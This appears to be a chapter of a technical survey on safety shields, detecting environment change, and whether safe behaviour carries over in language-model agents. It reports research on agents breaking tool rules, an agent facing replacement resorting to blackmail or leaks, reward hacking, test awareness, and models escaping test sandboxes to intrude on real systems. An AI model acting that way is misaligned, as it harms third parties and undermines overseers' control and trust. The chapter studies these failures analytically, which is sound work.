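Pooling old data with new data can hide a change in the environment. Suppose the robot slid too far in 50 of 1,000 recorded attempts on dry concrete. The floor then gets wet, and the robot slides too far in 30 of the next 50 attempts. A program that pools all the data estimates the probability of sliding too far at 80/1,050, or 7.6 per cent, although the rate on the wet floor is 60 per cent. The formula above puts the upper end of the interval at only about 16 per cent. The shields of Galesloot and colleagues and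 of Brorholt and colleagues both assume that the environment does not change, so neither guarantee covers this case.

Giving more weight to recent data helps only after errors have started. Adaptive conformal prediction is designed to keep the long-run error rate at 2 per cent, which allows 200 errors over 10,000 steps. Those errors could all occur in the first 200 steps after a spill. SOOPER's networks may also all make the same wrong prediction if they were trained on dry floors and the wet floor looks the same on camera.

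A shield protects best when it relies on different information than the policy does. A bumper switch that cuts the motor, or a rule that caps speed at 1.4 metres per second, needs no forecast of friction. The rescue meal given when glucose falls below 60 mg/dL is a similar safeguard, since it depends only on the glucose sensor.

### Noticing the unfamiliar and asking for help

A robot can detect that something has changed by comparing its shield's forecasts with what happens next. Suppose forecast errors normally exceed a limit in 2 per cent of steps, independently of one another, and the robot raises an alarm when this happens in at least five of 50 steps. On an unchanged floor, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.3 per cent per 50 steps. If a spill raises the rate of large errors to 20 per cent, the chance of an alarm within 50 steps is about 98 per cent.

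At ten steps a second, 50 steps take five seconds, and a robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 10 metres in that time. The false alarms also add up to more than two an hour. A more sensitive alarm would react sooner but interrupt more often.

The diabetes study shows how hard it can be to recognize a change from recent data. The predictor's fitted weights should describe the individual patient. When the researchers matched samples of these weights to the average weights of 90 simulated patients, they identified the right patient 32 per cent of the time. Guessing would have succeeded 1 per cent of the time, so the weights carry information, but a monitor that used such matches to check whether a patient still responds as before would make many mistakes.

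The system can ask a person instead of deciding alone. The forecasting shield intervened in 28 to 34 per cent of decisions for the seven competent algorithms. Checking each of these with a nurse would mean asking 81 to 97 times a day for every patient, and the nurse would probably soon approve requests without reading them. It would be more practical to ask only when no available action seems safe. In those cases, the adaptive shield takes the action with the best score, and the shield of Brorholt and colleagues allows actions almost as safe as the safest one.

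Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when real changes are rare. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 trips a day and ten of them involve something unfamiliar. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others will report nine real cases and about 100 false ones, and will miss one. To judge whether a detector is useful, operators therefore need both its miss rate and its false alarm rate, measured on changes that its designers did not use to tune it. They cannot work out either rate from the share of decisions in which a shield intervenes.

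Help also has to arrive in time. The warehouse robot can usually stop and wait for a person if it is not blocking an exit. Waiting is riskier for a system that doses insulin, because the patient's glucose keeps changing while the nurse reads the message, and insulin already injected keeps working for hours. Such a system has to ask for help before it gives the dose, and its designers have to choose a safe default for when nobody answers.

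## Carrying safe behaviour to new tasks in language-model agents

The warehouse robot always has the same task and only the floor, load or layout changes, whereas a language-model agent gets a different task with almost every request. A language model is a neural network that continues a text. It becomes an agent when engineers connect it to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service, so that some of what it writes triggers actions outside the conversation.

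### The model as a policy

A language model fits the definition of a policy. It observes all the text so far, including its instructions, the user's request, its own earlier output and the results from its tools. Its action is the next piece of text, which may be a sentence for the user or a command to a tool.

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, give the training objective for a model that learns to use a search engine. In simplified form, it is to maximize

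average of r(x, y) − β D(π, π₀),

where x is a prompt from the training collection, y is the model's output including its searches, and r is the reward, mainly for a correct final answer. D is the Kullback–Leibler distance between the model's outputs and those of π₀, the model before this training, and β sets how strongly training holds the model close to π₀. Both terms are averages over the training prompts. If those are all harmless questions, neither term measures how the model's response to harmful requests is changing.

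A language model may move from conversation to tool use after training. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) compare an agent's work with the short scenarios that many safety tests put to chat models. A typical scenario states the morally relevant facts in a few lines and asks the model what it would do. An agent might have to pick the same facts out of a stream of emails, lunch plans and policy documents. It acts through many small commands, each of which may look harmless, and reacts to their results. The software around it may also add memory and prompts for planning. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the usual safety training has the same limitation as these tests, because it mostly compares pairs of short text answers.

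The task itself can also be new, and an agent that has only worked in test environments may end up on live systems. After any of these changes, the agent can remain skilled but stop behaving safely, similar to goal misgeneralization in games.

### Why a safe action can depend more sharply on the task

Suppose a fallen rack lies between the warehouse robot and the dock. If the robot ignores the rack and drives straight at the dock, moving the dock by 10 centimetres barely changes its heading. But if the robot avoids the rack, the same move can change whether it should pass on the left or the right. A policy trained with two dock positions may drive into the rack if it handles a third by averaging what it did for those two.

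Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, prove a version of this for linear control. The state x, the command u and the disturbance w are lists of numbers, and

x_next = Ax + Bu + Dw.

At each step the reward is −xᵀQx − uᵀRu, which penalizes deviations of the state x from zero and large commands u. The matrix Q defines the task by setting how much each deviation matters. For each Q, the best controller multiplies the state by a matrix K(Q). The ordinary controller, K_unsafe, maximizes the expected return under random disturbances. The safe controller, K_safe, maximizes the lowest return over all disturbance sequences up to a given total size, so it solves a linear case of the worst-case problem.

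The Lipschitz constant of K measures how sharply the controller can change with the task. It is the largest value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ over all pairs of tasks. Slutzky and colleagues prove that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe),

where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a state, and similarly for B and R⁻¹. The proof needs three conditions:

- Deviations die out quickly without any control. The exact requirement amounts to ‖A‖ < 1 / [1 + √2(1 + ‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)].
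- A, B and D are symmetric, and all four matrices commute, so that the problem splits into separate one-dimensional problems for some tasks.
- At least one of the directions that determine α has non-zero entries in A and D. The number α lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 if a single direction has the slowest decay, the strongest effect of commands and the cheapest commands.

A one-dimensional example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the robot follows a groove that leaves only a tenth of any sideways drift after one step, and set B, D and R to 1. The task is a single number q, the penalty on drift. For small q, the ordinary controller corrects about 0.10q of the drift at each step, because most of the drift would disappear anyway. The safe controller prepares for the worst disturbance, which keeps pushing the same way, so the present drift helps predict the next push. It therefore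 corrects 1.11q of the drift, up to a maximum of 0.1. If q rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the ordinary correction grows by about 0.004 and the safe one by about 0.044. The true ratio of the two Lipschitz constants is 11, while the theorem guarantees only 1.7.

When the factor in front of Lip(K_unsafe) is below 1, the theorem does not guarantee that the safe controller changes more sharply than the ordinary one. With ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and α = 0.9, values that Slutzky and colleagues used in some experiments, the factor is 0.243/‖A‖. This is 4.9 when ‖A‖ is 0.05, but only 0.81 when ‖A‖ is 0.3. The first condition allows ‖A‖ up to about 0.36, so when ‖A‖ is between 0.243 and 0.36, every condition can hold and the safe controller might still change less sharply. The theorem does not apply to a robot on a flat floor, because the robot stays wherever a push leaves it, which makes ‖A‖ at least 1.

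Slutzky and colleagues therefore also estimated the ratio numerically. It was consistently above 1, both where the theorem's factor was below 1 and in 90 experiments on random systems that did not meet the conditions. But a Lipschitz constant reflects only the steepest change in the task space. A controller can change sharply in one small region and be easy to learn everywhere else, so an engineer cannot tell from the constant alone how large the errors on new tasks will be.

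### Copying safe and unsafe teachers

To measure those errors, Slutzky and colleagues trained networks to copy a safe or an unsafe teacher on some tasks, then compared each student with its teacher on other tasks. In the second of three settings, a simulated quadcopter flies to a target. One safe teacher avoids 25 forbidden cubes, and another withstands a force of up to a fifth of the quadcopter's weight. The students learned from flights to 30 targets and were tested on ten new ones.

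In the third setting, a language-model agent creates and updates customer records in a web application. The teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without seven safety rules in its instructions. One rule requires the agent to message the user before saving personal data, and another requires a warning before it enters a phone number with the wrong number of digits. The student, a Llama 3.2 model with about one billion parameters, trained on 24 tasks and was tested on six new ones.

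| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 1.2 | 1,266 |
| Linear control | Unsafe | 13 | 14 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids cubes | 0.6 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, withstands forces | 0.7 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Language-model agent | Safe | 16 | 26 |
| Language-model agent | Unsafe | 16 | 17 |

In the linear-control result, the student of the safe teacher fitted its training tasks better than the other student did, but had a much larger error on unseen tasks. A poor fit in training therefore cannot explain the larger error.

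The numbers are not comparable between settings. For linear control and the quadcopter, they are squared errors relative to the size of the teacher's output, multiplied by 10,000. For the language-model agent, they are the percentage of actions that do not exactly match the teacher's. The error with a safe teacher is about 89 times as large for linear control, 6 to 8 times for the quadcopter and 1.5 times for the language-model agent. Without squaring, the first two ratios are roughly 9 and 2.4 to 2.8.

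These figures measure how closely a student copies its teacher, not how often it has accidents or breaks rules. A quadcopter can copy its teacher almost perfectly and still clip a cube, or make a large error in open space without doing any harm. The language-model agent is scored by exact matching, but its safe teacher writes warnings in free text, so a student that gives the right warning in different words gets the same error as one that gives no warning. Part of the gap between 26 and 17 may therefore come from differences in wording.

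The students also learned by imitation, and the language model had to infer the seven rules from recorded actions without ever seeing them. An agent that is given the rules, or that learns by trial and error and is penalised for each violation, might carry them to new tasks more easily. Some safety rules also don't depend on the task. A speed cap is the same wherever the dock is, so a policy has nothing to extrapolate. The results are most concerning for rules whose correct application changes with the task, such as when to warn and which route to take.

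Training may also make an agent less responsive to its task. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes a language model with eight billion parameters that was trained on recordings of successful attempts in three environments. Between steps 20 and 800 of training, the model paid less attention to the task description and became more likely to persist with the original task's actions when the task was changed. This happened even though every recorded action began with a restatement of the task.

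### Safe in conversation, unsafe with tools

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compares how two models handled the same banking requests with and without a tool that transfers money. The rules set a limit of $1,000 per transfer and forbade splitting a larger payment. In one example, the user asked a model for a $2,000 transfer and called it an internal correction. The model refused and cited the limit when it didn't have the tool, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it did.

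The table shows how often the models broke the rules, or tried to, when they had the tool.

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Presented as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Presented as an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without the tool, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. Nor did Mistral, according to the abstract, but the detailed results show that it gave such advice in 2 to 18 per cent of cases for three kinds of request. The conditions with and without the tool also measure different things, since a model without a tool can break the rules only in words. The models are old by 2026 standards, and the experiment covers a single task. The experiment still shows that a correct refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what the same model will do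 with a tool. Rates of rule-breaking vary so much with the wording of the request that a test with only emergency requests would have made Llama look fairly safe.

Yu and colleagues ran the tool condition in two versions, one that blocked forbidden transfers and one that let them through. For requests with arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82 per cent of cases in the first version and completed one in 41 per cent in the second. The gap is hard to interpret because nothing blocked the transfers in the second version. Whatever the reason for the gap, testers who record only completed harm will miss every attempt that a filter stopped, and the next place the agent is deployed may have no such filter.

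Training a model to use a tool can weaken its earlier safety training. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen and Llama models, which already refused most harmful requests, to answer factual questions with a search engine. In this case, however, refusal rates stayed almost the same, rising from 91.8 to 92.5 per cent for Qwen and from 96.2 to 97.1 per cent for Llama. When Qwen refused, it often searched for something harmless instead, such as the legal consequences of a crime.

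This changed when the researchers prompted the models to search before they had a chance to refuse. A second language model scored how safe the search queries were. After search training, the scores were up to 68.6 per cent lower for Qwen and up to 69.6 per cent lower for Llama. The trained models also tended to go on to make more harmful searches. Llama often sent harmful queries even without such a prompt, despite its high refusal rate.

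The cause is probably the reward. Queries that closely repeat the question tend to find the answer, so training strengthens the habit of repeating it, and a harmful request then leads to a harmful query. Over 200 training steps, the models answered more questions correctly while their queries under early prompting became less safe. The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the reward based on how far each query moved the network's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful searches. This restored the earlier level of safety without lowering accuracy, even though the training questions were all harmless. Models can therefore learn to search without becoming less safe.

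In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to collect reward) in production training. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, standard safety training from human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks. Chat evaluations alone would therefore have missed the remaining misalignment.

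### When chat training carries over

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, report the opposite result. They started from Qwen 3.6-27B and a written description of how the model should behave, which they call a model spec. The model produced its own training material in these steps:

1. From a short list of subject areas and possible failures, the model writes 935 outlines of situations.
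2. It turns each outline into pairs of dilemmas that differ in one key fact, for example whether the agent has permission to act, so that the right response differs too. It also writes a checklist for grading each answer.
3. It checks that the checklist agrees with the spec and that the dilemma is hard enough for it to get at least one answer wrong. If a check fails, it revises the pair.
4. It answers the resulting 14,274 prompts and grades its own answers against the checklist and the spec. Training then either imitates the best answers, including the reasoning that led to them, or uses the grades as a reward.

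The training conversations all had a single turn and no tools, but the researchers then tested the model as an agent. In the Agentic Misalignment benchmark, an email agent learns that it faces replacement and can resort to blackmail, leak information or let a person die. The untrained model took such actions in 79.1 per cent of cases. Training the model to imitate the best answers lowered this to 3.8 per cent, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 9.0 per cent.

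The improvement was much smaller on AgentHarm, which measures how far an agent carries out harmful requests. The score fell from 22.6 to 14.8 with imitation and to 14.9 with reinforcement learning. The model still completed harmless tasks as well as before, so it had not simply learned to refuse more often.

Much of the gain on the first benchmark does not depend on the elaborate way of writing dilemmas. Training the model on simpler prompts of its own, with answers that reasoned about the spec, also lowered the rate, to 11.6 per cent. Results also vary between similar training runs, so a difference of a few points means little. Training on a quarter of the dilemmas gave a rate of 1.1 per cent, which was lower than training on all of them.

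Success on one benchmark did not ensure success on the other. Training with a reward based only on the checklists improved the AgentHarm score to 16.1 but was ineffective on Agentic Misalignment. Training with a reward based only on the spec worsened the AgentHarm score to 26.7.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may recognize an alignment test and behave differently in it. Agentic Misalignment has only three kinds of scenario, all of them dilemmas for an AI system. The training dilemmas differ from these in format but may cover similar subjects. The result is good evidence that safe behaviour can carry over from conversation to tool use, but weaker evidence about situations that nobody thought to include in the list of possible failures.

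Safe behaviour also has to survive later training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments that trained agents first for safety and then for helpfulness. It defines the persistence of safety as a fraction, which one can write as

[Safety(S, H) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)],

where S and H in brackets show which kinds of training the agent had, in order. If agents score 40 after helpfulness training alone, 80 after safety training alone and 70 after both, persistence is 0.75. In the experiments, the first stage changed the agents much more than the second, so much of the safety gain remained. A penalty held the agents close to their starting point in the second stage, but the first stage had the same kind of penalty, so the penalty alone does not explain the result.

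Other safety training weakens when a model is trained further. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), two versions of Llama 3 that had been trained to refuse harmful requests were then trained on 7,473 school mathematics problems. Both became less safe, although the problems had nothing to do with harm. The decline in safety was smaller for the version trained with NEST, the paper's own method.

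### What separates the cases

Whether safe behaviour carries over to a new task may depend on whether the model can detect what makes an action harmful. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that a model can learn to recognize dangerous text because it is dangerous whoever asked for it, but that a command to delete a user's account is the same text whether or not the user has authorized the deletion. They conclude that training cannot make actions safe, and that software outside the model should check each command against the permissions the user has granted.

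SIGMA counts against the strongest form of this claim. It pairs dilemmas that differ in facts such as whether permission was given, and training on them improved behaviour with tools. But this can work only if the text contains the relevant fact, so an outside check is still necessary when permission is recorded somewhere the model cannot read. In the banking results, the models broke the transfer limit and the ban on splitting even though both were in their instructions, so missing information does not explain those failures.

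The cases also differ in what training rewarded. SIGMA rewarded the model for weighing a request against the facts and the spec, while search training rewarded only correct answers in the right format. It did not reward the models for refusing harmful requests or searching for something safer instead, which they had already learned to do. It favoured queries that repeat the request, and this discouraged safer ones. The models still refused as often as before when they were not given early prompting, but their queries became much less safe when they were.

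Reasoning before acting also seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the reasoning their trained models normally write before answering, the rate on Agentic Misalignment rose from 3.8 to 38.4 per cent for the model trained by imitation and from 9.0 to 32.5 per cent for the other. Both rates were still far below the untrained model's 84.0 per cent without reasoning, so part of the improvement does not depend on reasoning. The search models failed in a similar way when a prompt made them act before they could refuse. Slutzky and colleagues' language model also learned to output actions directly. A model that instead reads a rule and works out what the rule requires in the present task may not need to learn a separate safe response for every task. That would fit Slutzky and colleagues' suggestion to look for representations that simplify the link between task and safe action,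 but their experiments did not test it.

Anthropic's study also started with a model that was already misaligned and tried to repair it, while SIGMA started with an ordinary model, so both results can be right. An engineer can't predict from either result how another model will behave with a particular set of tools. To find out, the engineer has to test the agent with those tools on tasks absent from its training and count attempted violations.

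### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several agents crossed from test environments to live systems without anyone intending it. According to a statement by Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and accessed production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for machine-learning models and data. In response, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems of three organizations.

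Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six of them. In each case, the model's instructions wrongly stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

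The false instruction had the same effect as a faulty sensor. The assigned exercise was to break into a simulated system, but doing the same to a real company was an intrusion. A model that trusted its instructions could do serious harm with no change in its skill or goal.

According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that the system was real, while an internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. A false instruction can explain why Opus 4.7 started, but not why it continued after recognizing this.

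Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate does not measure how likely a model is to continue once it reaches a real system, because most runs may never have come near one. The relevant cases are the few in which a model found out where it was, and these include both continuing and stopping.

Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. Two of the three organizations had not detected the activity, so operators cannot count on the affected party to alert them. An independent check of the network connection before each run would have caught the error in Anthropic's tests, but it would not have been enough in OpenAI's case, where the models found a way out of an isolated environment.
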